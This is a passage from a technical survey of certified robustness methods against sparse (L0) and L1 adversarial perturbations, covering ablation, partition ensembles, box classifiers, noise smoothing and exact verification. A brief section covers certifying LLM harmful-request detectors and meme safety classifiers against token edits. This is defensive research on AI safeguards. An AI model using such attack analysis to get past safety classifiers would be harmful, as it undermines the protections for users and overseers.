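They compared the methods on the words that describe each paper in such a network, again stored as zeros and ones. Discrete noise with a single flip probability of 0.1 certified 2.03 changes on average, and ablation that kept a fifth of the entries certified 2.01. Discrete noise with flip probabilities of 0.01 for zeros and 0.8 for ones certified an average of 12.65 deletions or 4.94 additions. Ablation's large advantage over discrete noise on photographs disappeared on this data, probably because a random fifth of the entries consists almost entirely of zeros and carries little information about the paper.

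Bojchevski and colleagues also made Lee and colleagues' certificate much faster to compute. The original calculation grouped noisy copies by how many of their values differ from the original image and how many differ from the attacked image, which can give up to (d + 1)² regions. For ImageNet, this took about four days per noise level and radius, although one run covered every image. The values that the attacker left alone have the same noise in both cases, so they cancel out, as in the one-pixel example. Only the r changed values matter, and they give 2r + 1 regions. The new calculation produced the same certified accuracies in 2.5 milliseconds.

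The paper says randomized ablation gives up tightness for speed. Jia and colleagues' theorem contradicts this for a single predicted label, since it shows that the formula's guarantee is tight apart from negligible rounding. When ablation certifies less, as on the citation data, it does so because it removes information.

### Text and mixed inputs

In text, attackers change tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of pixels. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) certify detectors that label chatbot requests as harmful or safe, using copies of each request with random tokens masked or replaced. They treat finding the worst classifier as a knapsack problem, where the weight of each possible noisy text is its probability before the attack and its value is its probability after the attack. If the detector always gives a definite yes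 or no, each text must be included whole or not at all, which makes the bound slightly tighter. With random replacement, they certified a detector based on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 changed tokens.

Masking protects only against substitutions. If an attacker inserts one word at the start of a text, every later word shifts by one position, so the text differs from the original throughout when the two are compared position by position. Random deletion solves this because the remaining words close the gaps. The original and the altered text can then both shrink to the same shorter text, so their votes overlap again.

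*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the deletion rate for longer texts, because they can lose a larger share of their words and still be recognizable. In the basic version, every text above average length keeps about the same expected number of tokens. If the average text has 200 tokens and loses 90% of them, a text with 400 tokens loses 95%, and both keep about 20. Adversarial insertions and deletions also change the deletion rate, which complicates the proof of the certificate.

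On four text classification tasks, the adaptive versions raised the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average compared with masking and fixed-rate deletion, while reducing clean accuracy by at most 2%. Huang and colleagues also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That increase corresponds to only a few additional edits, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a text of 200 tokens, each extra edit multiplies the number of possible texts by about ten million.

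Some systems classify an image and a text together, and an attacker may alter both. Separate certificates for the image and the text don't guarantee robustness to a joint attack, because both changes can reduce the same margin of votes. Suppose the winning class has 75% of the votes, a permitted change to the text can affect 20% of them, and a permitted change to the image can affect another 20%. The class keeps a majority of at least 55% under either attack alone, but the two together could leave it with as little as 35%.

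In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive a joint certificate for changes to text tokens and small, dense changes to an image. They multiply the probability ratio for the text by the ratio for the image and rank every noisy text-image pair by the product. The continuous noise on the image removes ties between pairs, so a single cutoff on the product describes the worst-case classifier exactly.

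Delattre and colleagues compared this with a method closer to ablation, which keeps a random subset of the elements in the text and image. They tested both on memes that are harmful only when the picture and caption are combined. The subsampling method certified none of them, whatever share of the elements it kept. Random subsets rarely preserved the connection between caption and picture, so too few of the copies received the label "unsafe".

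## Deterministic L0 certificates from feature partitions and boxes

Randomized ablation samples its votes because there are too many ways to choose which pixels to keep to try them all. If the defender fixes a small number of pixel groups in advance, every vote can be counted and the certificate holds with certainty. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) introduced feature partition aggregation (FPA), which does this with groups that don't overlap.

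### One changed pixel, one changed vote

FPA splits an input's features (the pixels, for an image) into T disjoint sets and trains a separate submodel on each. A submodel predicts a label from its own set alone, and the ensemble returns the label with the most votes.

Because every pixel belongs to exactly one set, changing it can alter at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up and cuts the lead by two. The prediction therefore survives any change to

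$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{v_1-v_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

pixels, where v₁ and v₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up. Ties go to the label with the smaller index, so t is 1 if the runner-up has the smaller index and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 18 submodels vote for "dog" and 5 for "cat". Six changed pixels can bring the vote to 12 against 11, which "dog" still wins, but a seventh can make it 11 against 12. The tie rule matters only when the lead is an even number. With 18 votes against 6, six changes can produce a 12–12 tie, so the certificate is 6 pixels if "dog" has the smaller index and 5 if "cat" does.

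### Why the certificate also covers training data

An attacker may also alter the training images. If the attacker changes the top-left pixel in every training image, only the submodel that reads this pixel trains on altered data. The others train on the same data as before, and since their training is deterministic, their votes stay the same. If the attacker also changes that pixel in the test image, it affects the same submodel again, so the pixel counts only once against the certificate.

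Hammoudeh and Lowd give the example of a sensor network in which each feature comes from a different sensor. An attacker who controls one sensor can falsify one feature in every record, in both training and use. Randomized ablation doesn't cover this attack because it assumes clean training data. Certificates that bound the number of corrupted training records don't cover it either, because they usually tolerate corruption in less than 1% of records.

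The guarantee assumes that the training labels are correct, because every submodel uses all of them, so one false label could affect every vote. To remove this assumption, Hammoudeh and Lowd describe either dividing the training examples among the submodels as well, or letting each submodel see all the examples but only its own share of the labels. The same formula then covers changed features and flipped labels together, but each submodel has even less to learn from.

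### What each submodel loses

With T submodels, no certificate can exceed T/2 pixels. Adding submodels raises this limit but leaves each one with fewer pixels. The table shows the trade-off on CIFAR-10, using the better of two voting rules. A single network of the same design, given the whole image, reaches 95.4% accuracy.

| Submodels | Pixels per submodel | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius | Ceiling |
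|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 205 | 91.8% | 2 | 2 |
| 25 | 41 | 78.6% | 8 | 12 |
| 55 | 19 | 70.3% | 11 | 27 |
| 115 | 9 | 62.4% | 13 | 57 |
| 250 | 4 | 53.5% | 5 | 125 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 35.5% | none | 512 |

The choice of pixels matters as well as their number. Neighboring pixels carry nearly the same information, and the main object is usually near the center, so a good set is spread evenly over the image. With T submodels, Hammoudeh and Lowd give each one every T-th pixel in reading order. With 25 submodels, this strided partition certified 25.0% of CIFAR-10 images against 12 changed pixels, versus 14.2% for a random partition. Some strides work badly, such as a stride of 32 on a 32-pixel-wide image, where each submodel would see only a single column.

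The sets may also overlap, but finding the exact certificate is then NP-hard in general. In tests with a bound that is easier to compute, overlapping sets often did slightly better than random disjoint ones, but on CIFAR-10 they almost never beat the strided partition.

### A second round of voting

Under the plain vote, submodels that vote for a label outside the top two contribute nothing to the certificate. Hammoudeh and Lowd recover some of the information in those submodels with a run-off election, a rule that Rezaei and colleagues had proposed for defenses against corrupted training data. The first round selects the two labels with the most votes. In the second round, every submodel votes for whichever of the two it scores higher.

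Suppose that 25 submodels give "dog" 11 votes, "cat" 8 and six other labels one each. The plain vote certifies robustness to only one changed pixel. If the other six submodels all prefer "dog" to "cat", "dog" wins the second round 17 to 8, a lead that survives four changed pixels. An attacker could instead try to push "dog" out of the top two or replace "cat" with a stronger opponent, so the certificate is based on whichever attack needs the fewest changes.

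### Comparison with randomized ablation

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested FPA on two image datasets and two tabular regression datasets, Weather and Ames. The task is to predict a temperature to within 3 °C for Weather and a house price to within 15% for Ames. For both, the ensemble returns the median of the submodels' predictions. The median is below a limit when most of the predictions are, so checking it is equivalent to a two-way vote. The same certificate therefore applies, and a run-off would not change the result.

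The first table gives the median certified radius, in pixels for images and in columns for tabular data.

| Dataset | Features | Ablation, original certificate | Ablation, tighter certificate | FPA, plain vote | FPA, run-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 7 | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| MNIST | 784 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| Weather | 128 | 0 | 1 | 4 | – |
| Ames | 352 | 1 | 1 | 3 | – |

The second gives clean accuracy and the gain in certification speed over ablation with the tighter certificate.

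| Dataset | FPA at its own best radius | FPA at ablation's best radius | Ablation at its best radius | Speed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62.4% | 75.0% | 64.7% | 743 times |
| MNIST | 87.2% | 96.1% | 93.1% | 235 times |
| Weather | 76.1% | 85.3% | 75.2% | 3,134 times |
| Ames | 65.5% | 84.6% | 67.2% | 1,082 times |

FPA certifies inputs faster than ablation because it runs each submodel once per input, whereas ablation classifies 100,000 copies of each input. On CIFAR-10, this cuts certification time from 5.4 seconds per image to 7 milliseconds. However, training FPA's 115 CIFAR-10 submodels on a single machine took about ten times as long as training the one network that ablation needs.

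The MNIST baseline of 10 pixels is higher than the 8 that Levine and Feizi first published because Hammoudeh and Lowd also ran ablation with the later certificate from Jia and colleagues. That certificate compares the winning label with the runner-up instead of with all other labels combined. Jia and colleagues had not tested it on MNIST. With the original certificate, Hammoudeh and Lowd also got 8.

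The difference matters most when each copy keeps few pixels, because the votes then scatter over many labels. With 25 pixels kept and 10 changed, the attacker can affect about 28% of the copies. If the top label gets 70% of the votes and the runner-up gets 10%, the prediction fails the original test, which requires 78%, but passes the later one, which requires a lead of 56 points. The best setting therefore moved from 45 kept pixels to 25, and clean accuracy fell from 96.9% to 93.1%. FPA's plain vote has a median of 9 on MNIST, one pixel worse than this stronger baseline.

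Partitioning alone does not reduce the share of votes an attacker can affect. Ten changed pixels can affect 10 of FPA's 115 submodels, or 8.7% of the votes. If ablation keeps nine pixels per copy, about as many as each submodel receives, ten changed pixels affect 8.5% of the copies. FPA's advantage must therefore come from better votes and better use of them. On CIFAR-10, FPA with a plain vote certifies 47.7% of images against 13 changed pixels, compared with 47.5% for ablation with the tighter certificate. The run-off raises FPA's figure to 50.0%.

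FPA's advantage over ablation depends on how much clean accuracy the defender gives up. On CIFAR-10, at about 78% clean accuracy, FPA has a median of 8 pixels and ablation has 7. At about 62%, the medians are 13 and 10. The relative gains on tabular data are large partly because FPA used boosted decision trees, while ablation had to use linear models because boosted trees can't easily handle ablated inputs. When FPA used linear submodels too, its medians fell to 3 on Weather and 2 on Ames, still above ablation's 1.

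### A certificate at the usual CIFAR-10 budget

With 180 submodels and a run-off, FPA certified 41.6% of CIFAR-10 images against changes to any 24 pixels, which also covers the usual test budget of 20. Ablation reached 37.3% with the tighter certificate and 29.0% with the original one.

The two-patch attack showed that the true robust accuracy of the adversarially trained sTRADES network at 20 pixels is at most 46.7%. This is only about five points above the accuracy FPA guarantees, and the true figure could be below that guarantee. sTRADES is still much more accurate on unperturbed images, at 89.8% compared with 56.4% for FPA with 185 submodels.

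Defenses built for patches can certify more images than FPA, but only for some patch shapes. For example, (de)randomized smoothing certified 72.7% of images against the 24-pixel rectangle shape it handled best and none against the one it handled worst. FPA's 41.6% applies to patches of every shape and to scattered pixels.

### Looking inside the submodels

FPA's certificate assumes that the attacker controls the vote of any submodel that reads a changed pixel. This is often too pessimistic, because a submodel that reads 41 pixels may well predict the same class when one of them changes.

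*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) drops the equivalent assumption for ensembles that split up the training examples. Its method, EnsembleCert, uses exact certificates for the individual submodels, which are efficient to compute for sufficiently wide neural networks. When the submodels were robust, a few partitions gave stronger guarantees than very many.

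Their attacker flips training labels, so the result doesn't directly apply to changed pixels. If it carried over, FPA could use fewer, larger pixel sets and recover some of its lost accuracy. A pixel version would require knowing which changes each submodel withstands. Exact verifiers, such as the one by Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, can establish this for ordinary networks.

Other recent work extends voting certificates to graphs and to the task of identifying altered features. *AGNNCert* (2025) builds on a defense that divides a graph into subgraphs, classifies each one and takes a vote. The earlier defense generally covered changes to either the links or the node features, and could not handle nodes added by an attacker. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) addresses successful attacks on a vote over groups of features. To change the result, the attacker must change the votes of groups that contain altered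 features. The method ranks features by their importance to the new answer, and comes with a proof that at least a certain number of the altered ones appear near the top.

### When can a robust classifier exist?

Voting defenses make no assumptions about the distribution of images. In *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024) instead examine which distributions make it possible for a classifier to resist k changed values.

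Their first theorem gives a necessary condition. Consider all possible images with n values between 0 and 1, which together form a cube of volume 1. If a classifier errs on at most a share δ of images under attack, then for at least one class there is a region S that contains a share of at least 1 − δ of the class's images and satisfies

$$\mathrm{Vol}(S)\le C\,e^{-k^2/n},\qquad C=\frac{1}{1-\mathrm{Vol}(A)}$$

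where A is the part of the cube that the classifier assigns to that class. Pal and colleagues call such a class localized.

The proof uses the fact that, in a high-dimensional cube, most points are within a modest number of coordinate changes of any set that isn't very small. Applied to the set of points outside A, this means that only a small volume inside A is more than k changes away from a wrong answer. For a classifier to be robust, nearly all of the class's images must lie in that small volume.

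The condition is weak at realistic budgets. For MNIST, n is 784, so the exponential factor is 0.81 when k = 13. If A fills a tenth of the cube, the region S may still occupy 90% of it. The condition becomes strict only when k is well above √n, which is 28 here.

Localization isn't sufficient because the regions of two classes might overlap, so the second theorem also requires separation. Suppose each class has a region that contains at least a share 1 − δ of its images, and at most a share γ of its images lie within 2k changes of another class's region. Then some classifier errs on at most a share δ + γ of images under attack. This classifier assigns an image to a class if the image is within k changes of that class's region and no other. The required distance is 2k because the attacker can move an image k changes away from its own region, and the image must still be more than k changes from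 every other region.

### Classifying by the nearest box

The true regions may have complicated shapes, so Pal and colleagues approximate them with boxes. A box B sets a lower limit aᵢ and an upper limit bᵢ for every pixel, and each box has a label. The L0 distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their limits:

$$\mathrm{dist}(x,B)=\#\{i: x_i<a_i \ \text{or}\ x_i>b_i\}$$

The L0 distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their limits, because only those pixels have to change for the image to enter the box. For example, if the limits for three pixels are 0 to 0.3, 0.1 to 0.4 and 0.4 to 0.8, the image (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) has distance 1, because only its first pixel is outside. This distance is hard to compute for general sets, but for a box it takes one pass over the pixels.

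The classifier, Box-NN, returns the label of the nearest box. Let d₁ be the distance to that box and d₂ the distance to the nearest box with a different label. Changing one pixel can raise d₁ by at most 1 and lower d₂ by at most 1, so the answer stays the same as long as

$$k<\frac{d_2-d_1}{2}$$

If the distances are 40 and 67, changing 13 pixels can at most bring them to 53 and 54, so the image is certified for 13 pixels. If they are 40 and 66, 13 changes could produce a tie, so the image is certified for only 12.

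Training has to move the limits of the boxes so that these margins grow. Gradient methods can't do this directly, because a small shift in a limit usually leaves the count of outside pixels unchanged. Pal and colleagues start with narrow boxes around randomly chosen training images, extending 0.1 in each direction, and make four changes to the objective:

- They replace the count with how far the pixels lie outside their limits in total, which is the L1 distance to the box:

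$$\sum_i \max(a_i-x_i,0)+\max(x_i-b_i,0)$$

- They replace the minimum over boxes with a weighted average that favors the nearest ones, so that each step adjusts many boxes instead of one or two.
- They cap each image's margin at 50, so that a few very distant boxes don't dominate training.
- They count the margins of misclassified images as negative, so that these images also influence the boxes.

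### Results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

In Pal and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, Box-NN has lower certified accuracy than ablation and FPA at small pixel budgets but higher certified accuracy over most of the remaining range. Its median certified radius is 13 pixels, compared with 12 for FPA with a run-off and 10 for ablation with the tighter certificate. On Fashion-MNIST, its median is 22 pixels, compared with 16 for ablation. The Fashion-MNIST comparison uses only the original ablation certificate and omits FPA, so Box-NN's advantage there may be smaller than it looks.

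The one-pixel lead on MNIST is also uncertain. The theorem requires k to be strictly less than half the margin, but the paper's formula for certified accuracy also counts images where k equals half the margin. If the curves follow that formula, the certified radius of every image with an even margin is one pixel too large, and the true median could be 12, the same as FPA's.

Box-NN has no results on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet because Pal and colleagues could not train it efficiently on more complicated datasets. They blame the requirement that every box be aligned with the pixel axes. Such a box limits each pixel separately, so it can't express a relation such as "this pixel is darker than its neighbor". MNIST digits are centered on a black background, so one range per pixel describes many images of the same digit. Photographs of dogs have no such common ranges, since the dog's position and color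 vary too much. Pal and colleagues suggest using more flexible shapes, even if this makes the distance calculation somewhat slower.

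## Certificates for L1 perturbations

Certificates that count how many votes a changed pixel can affect don't work under an L1 budget, because a perturbation spread thinly over the image can change every pixel, and with it every ablated copy and every FPA submodel's input. Most L1 certificates instead add random noise to all the values and take a majority vote over many noisy copies. If the noise is much larger than the perturbation, most noisy copies of the attacked image could just as well have come from the original, so the vote can't change much.

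### Overlapping cubes

Suppose each value of an image x gets independent noise drawn uniformly between −b and b. The noisy copies of x then fill a cube centered at x with sides of length 2b. The copies of the attacked image x + δ fill the same cube shifted by δ. Where the cubes overlap, the copies of both images have the same density and the base classifier gives the same answers, so the attack can change only the votes from outside the overlap.

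The overlap is a box whose side in direction i has length 2b − |δᵢ|, so the share of copies outside it is

$$1-\prod_i\left(1-\frac{|\delta_i|}{2b}\right)\;\le\;\sum_i\frac{|\delta_i|}{2b}=\frac{\|\delta\|_1}{2b}$$

For example, let b = 1 and suppose the attacker changes one value by 0.3 and another by 0.5. The overlap contains about 64% of the copies (0.85 × 0.75). The attack can affect the other 36%, slightly less than the bound of 40%.

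If the winning class has a share p of the votes, it keeps at least p − ‖δ‖₁/2b after the attack. It still has a majority as long as

$$\|\delta\|_1<2b\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

Lee and colleagues stated this certificate in 2019 but did not test it. It cannot exceed b, even if the vote is unanimous. As with randomized ablation, the defender estimates p from a sample and uses a lower confidence bound.

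### Laplace noise and the best shape

Laplace noise is usually small but occasionally very large, with a density proportional to e^(−|t|/s) for a scale s. Shifting the image by δ changes the density of the noisy copies at any point by a factor of at most e^(‖δ‖₁/s). The losing classes, which have a combined share of 1 − p, can therefore grow to at most (1 − p)e^(‖δ‖₁/s). Requiring this to stay below one half gives the radius published by Teng, Lee and Yuan:

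$$R=-s\,\log\bigl(2(1-p)\bigr)$$

In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) derived both certificates from one formula, R = F⁻¹(p), where F(t) is the probability that the noise on a single value is below t. They also proved that no larger radius can be certified from p alone. This is because the base classifier might look at only one value and pick the winning class whenever the noise on that value is below R. The class then has a share F(R) = p, and raising the value by R lowers that share to F(0), which is one half.

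The table compares the radii for noise with a standard deviation of 1, which corresponds to b = √3 and s = 1/√2.

| Winner's vote share | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 75% | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 1.39 | 1.28 | 1.14 |
| 99% | 1.70 | 2.33 | 2.77 |
| 99.9% | 1.73 | 3.09 | 4.39 |

Uniform noise gives a larger radius than Laplace noise up to a vote share of about 94%. Above that, Laplace noise gives the larger radius, which is unbounded in theory but limited in practice by the number of samples. With 100,000 unanimous votes and 99.9% confidence, the lower bound on p is about 99.993%, and the Laplace radius is about 6.3.

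Yang and colleagues give a geometric explanation for why uniform noise does better at lower vote shares. A small shift affects the copies in a thin layer along the edge of the noise region, so the best region has the smallest possible cross-section in the directions the attacker prefers. An L1 attacker gets the most from its budget by moving along a single axis, and a cube is the best shape against such moves. The theorem applies to images that the smoothed classifier barely gets right, with p close to one half, so it doesn't contradict the lower rows of the table.

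### Using the box constraint

The example that makes the formula tight puts the whole perturbation on one value. For radii above 1, this is impossible in a real image, because no value can move by more than 1. Voracek and Hein (2023), in *Improved l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints*, derived new formulas that account for this limit. They report significantly larger L1 certificates with the same classifiers and the same noise, so a defender can use the formulas without retraining.

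The cube argument shows one way the constraint can improve the certificate. The bound of ‖δ‖₁/2b is exact without the constraint, because the worst attack puts the whole change into one value. Under the constraint, each value can change by at most 1, so a total change of 3 must involve at least three values. Some noisy copies then fall outside the overlap in several directions at once, but the attack can change each copy's vote only once.

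At a noise level of 1 and a vote share of 90%, this raises the uniform-noise radius from 1.39 to 1.54. At a noise level of 3.5, the highest Yang and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, it raises the radius from 4.85 to 5.94. The gain is larger with more noise because the certified perturbation must be spread over more values.

### Splitting noise

Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, replaced added noise with random thresholds, which removes the need for sampling. In the version for b of at least 0.5, their splitting noise treats each image value xᵢ as follows:

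1. Draw a threshold τᵢ uniformly between 0 and 2b.
2. If τᵢ is below 1, it splits the valid range into two intervals. Replace xᵢ with the midpoint of the interval that contains it.
3. If τᵢ is 1 or more, there is no split. Replace xᵢ with 0.5, the midpoint of the whole range.

With a threshold of 0.6, a value of 0.2 becomes 0.3, the midpoint between 0 and 0.6. If an attacker raises the 0.2 to 0.5, the result is still 0.3. The attack changes the result only if the threshold falls between the old value and the new one, which happens with probability |δᵢ|/2b.

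The probability that at least one value differs is at most the sum of these probabilities, ‖δ‖₁/2b. This is the same bound as for uniform noise, but its proof doesn't require the thresholds to be independent, because the probability that at least one of several events occurs never exceeds the sum of their probabilities, even if the events are dependent.

Added noise does need to be independent across values. For example, an attacker might change a two-value image from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.4), an L1 distance of 0.4. If both values receive the same noise, the difference between them stays at 0.6 in every noisy copy of the original and 0.2 in every noisy copy of the attacked image. If the classifier checks whether this difference exceeds 0.4, the share of votes for the original class falls from 100% to 0%. For b = 0.5, the cube bound would have allowed a change of only 40 percentage points.

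### An exact average

Because the thresholds may depend on each other, a single random number can determine them all. Levine and Feizi draw one base threshold τ and add a fixed offset vᵢ for each image value:

$$\tau_i=(\tau+v_i)\bmod 2b$$

The offsets are chosen pseudorandomly before training and never change. Image files store only 256 brightness levels, so τ only needs to take values halfway between neighboring levels. That leaves 2b × 255 possible values of τ, and the classifier can try every one. At a noise level of 3.5, this takes about 3,100 evaluations, compared with 100,000 random samples for uniform noise. With independent thresholds, a CIFAR-10 image would have about 3,100 to the power of 3,072 combinations.

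The offsets keep the copies informative, because if every value had the same threshold, about 92% of the copies at this noise level would be completely gray. With different offsets, every copy hides about 92% of its values and shows which side of a threshold the others lie on. This resembles randomized ablation, but each remaining value carries much less information.

Exact counting makes the certificate hold with certainty and lets it use the runner-up's true vote share, a change that also improved the ablation certificate. The radius becomes b(p₁ − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the top two classes. If the winner has 60% of the votes and the runner-up 20%, the radius is 0.4b, compared with 0.2b from the formula that uses only the winner's share.

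Splitting noise also makes the network's task easier when b is large. With uniform noise, any noisy value between 1 − b and b could have come from any original value, so the network must learn to ignore a wide range of numbers, whereas with splitting noise only 0.5 is uninformative. Levine and Feizi found that exact counting explained most of the improvement at medium noise levels, while the clearer representation mattered more at high noise levels. Training a separate network to remove the noise did not eliminate the difference between the two methods.

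One drawback of the dependence between thresholds is that it can remove the gain from the box constraint calculated above. That gain relies on independent noise, where some copies fall outside the overlap in several directions at once. With one shared random number, an attacker can look for values whose critical thresholds never occur in the same copy, so that the affected shares add up in full.

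### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table gives certified accuracy by L1 radius. Each entry comes from the noise level that worked best at that radius, so no single network achieves all of a row's figures. Each splitting-noise entry is also the better of the results with and without stability training, which penalizes the network for predicting differently on clean and noisy versions of an image.

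| Dataset and method | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 | Radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 39% | 16% | 7% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 59% | 43% | 27% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform with stability training | 60% | 47% | 39% | 28% |
| CIFAR-10, splitting noise | 63% | 51% | 43% | 36% |
| ImageNet, Laplace | 40% | 26% | 19% | 14% |
| ImageNet, uniform | 49% | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| ImageNet, uniform with stability training | 55% | 48% | 43% | 39% |

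The splitting-noise results are from Levine and Feizi, and the others are from Yang and colleagues. At radius 3 on CIFAR-10, splitting noise certified 42.67% of images, compared with 38.55% when Levine and Feizi reran uniform noise with stability training. Without stability training, splitting noise certified 42.66%, and the network's clean accuracy was 65.4%, about eight points higher than with uniform noise. Certification took 0.41 seconds per image with splitting noise and 13.44 seconds with uniform noise. On ImageNet, splitting noise also beat uniform noise at all three noise levels tested, although stability training seemed to lower its clean accuracy when the noise was strong.

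Certified radii are similar on the two datasets, although an ImageNet image has 49 times as many values. Yang and colleagues prove that the L1 radius a method can certify doesn't grow with the size of the image if the method uses only the vote share and its noise still allows some classifier to distinguish images a fixed distance apart.

### What a radius of 3 covers

An L1 radius of 3 covers any change to one pixel of a color image, but not every change to two. At 255 brightness steps per channel, this radius allows 765 steps in total. An attacker can use them to turn one black pixel white, or to shift 765 values by one step each, which is about a quarter of the values in a CIFAR-10 image.

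The L1 certificate gives weak protection against changed pixels. Splitting noise certified about 43% of CIFAR-10 images at this radius, while randomized ablation certified 63.6% against changes to any five pixels. The L1 certificate is still useful because it also covers small changes spread across many pixels, which ablation can't.

It is also well below the usual L1 attack budget of 12. Neither uniform nor splitting noise can certify a radius above b without using the box constraint, and b was about 6.1 at the highest noise level in these tests. Certifying a radius of 12 would take about twice as much noise, and accuracy was already low at a radius of 4. These certificates therefore can't confirm the roughly 60% robust accuracy that Croce and Hein measured for their L1-trained network at that budget.

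### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports 81.0% certified accuracy at L1 radius 3 on CIFAR-10, compared with 29.2% for uniform smoothing. On ImageNet, the figures are 49.9% and 30.8%. The method needs no training on noisy images and takes 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image in the L2 tests, compared with 9.8 seconds for ordinary smoothing. The L1 comparison leaves out stability training and splitting noise, but 81.0% would still be nearly twice the best result in the table above.

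The method saves time by predicting how the network would vote on noisy copies without running it on them:

1. Run the network once on the clean image, and compute how its last hidden layer responds to tiny changes in each input value.
2. Assume that this linear response also holds for the full noise. Combine it with an estimate of the uncertainty in the last layer's weights, and approximate the resulting output scores by a Gaussian distribution.
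3. Convert that Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of class probabilities. The conversion formula ignores correlations between the scores of different classes.
4. Draw up to 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, and count how often the predicted class has the highest probability.
5. Compute a lower confidence bound on that share, and insert it as p into the usual radius formula.

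Lin and colleagues describe the result as a formal guarantee, but the confidence bound in step 5 covers only the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes. Their main theorem bounds the error of step 3 when the output scores vary little, but they don't compute the constant in this bound, and the certified radius doesn't account even for this error. No result bounds the error of the linear approximation in step 2, which can be large because the noise is not small. The supporting theory also assumes Gaussian noise, while the 81.0% uses the radius formula for uniform noise.

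The guarantee is therefore at most an approximate statement about a linear model of the network around one image, and it doesn't hold for the network or its smoothed version. The conversion to a Dirichlet distribution adds its own error, so the guarantee isn't proven even for the linear model.

The paper's own comparisons suggest that the error is large. Lin and colleagues certified 9.1% of images at radius 3 when they applied ordinary uniform smoothing to a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise. They report 81.0% with their own method on a network trained the same way. The two figures should roughly agree if both procedures estimate the same vote share. The L2 results show the same discrepancy even at radius 0, where a certificate only requires the right class to win a majority of the noisy copies. Sampling the real votes confirmed such a majority for 8.4% of images, compared with the 85.4%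 they report for the new method.

Training on noisy images considerably raises the certified accuracy of ordinary smoothing, because the network becomes better at classifying noisy copies. In the L2 tests, however, it slightly lowered the certified accuracy of Laplace-Bridged Smoothing. Lin and colleagues attribute this to output scores that fit the approximation less well. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that the method's certified accuracy doesn't reliably reflect how well the network handles noise.

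The 81.0% seems unlikely to still hold for the original network without noise, since Su, Vargas and Sakurai fooled a CIFAR-10 network on most of their test images with one-pixel changes, which all lie within radius 3. They attacked a different network, so their result doesn't disprove the claim, and Lin and colleagues report no attacks on their own networks. Running L1-APGD within the claimed radii would be a simple test, because one successful attack on a certified image would disprove its certificate for the original network.

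### Bounds computed during training

Some methods train the network to minimize a provable upper bound on its worst-case loss, without using noise. Croce and Hein proposed provable training for all p-norms in 2020. *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training* (Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues, 2021) introduces RUB, a method specifically for L1. RUB writes each layer as the sum of a convex and a concave function to replace the infinitely many perturbations in the L1 ball with a finite set of cases. There are twice as many cases as input values, or 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image, so memory use rises steeply with image size. Bertsimas and colleagues found RUB substantially more robust than earlier methods against larger perturbations. Their simpler variant, aRUB, also works for other norms but relies on a linear approximation of the network, and they claim a provable bound only for RUB.

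## Covering designs for exact few-pixel verification

The pixel certificates described so far apply to classifiers designed to be certifiable, for example by voting over ablated copies or splitting the pixels among submodels. Exact verification, by contrast, works on an ordinary trained network. Given one image and a budget of k pixels, an exact verifier that finishes either proves that no allowed change alters the network's prediction or finds one that does, leaving no case where attacks have failed but robustness is unproven.

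Exact verification is difficult because an attacker can choose 5 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image in about 2.4 trillion ways (Deng, He and colleagues, *FOCUSBRANCH*, 2026). The table shows how long one GPU would take to check every pixel set separately, assuming 16 milliseconds per check. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues measured about that time on a small network in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024).

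| Pixel budget k | Pixel sets in a 28 × 28 image | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 307 thousand | 1.4 hours |
| 3 | 80 million | 15 days |
| 4 | 15.6 billion | 8 years |
| 5 | 2.4 trillion | 1,200 years |
| 6 | 316 trillion | 160,000 years |

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen call this approach infeasible for any budget above 2.

### One box for many pixel sets

The L0 set is a union of boxes, one for each choice of k pixels. A verifier can check many of them at once with a larger box, which lets every pixel in a bigger set S take any color and holds the rest of the image x fixed:

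$$B_S(x)=\{\,x' \;:\; 0\le x'\le 1,\;\; x'_i=x_i \text{ for every pixel } i\notin S\,\}$$

If the network makes the same prediction on the whole box, no attack that changes only pixels in S can succeed. One proof for a set of 34 pixels therefore covers all 46,376 groups of four pixels inside it.

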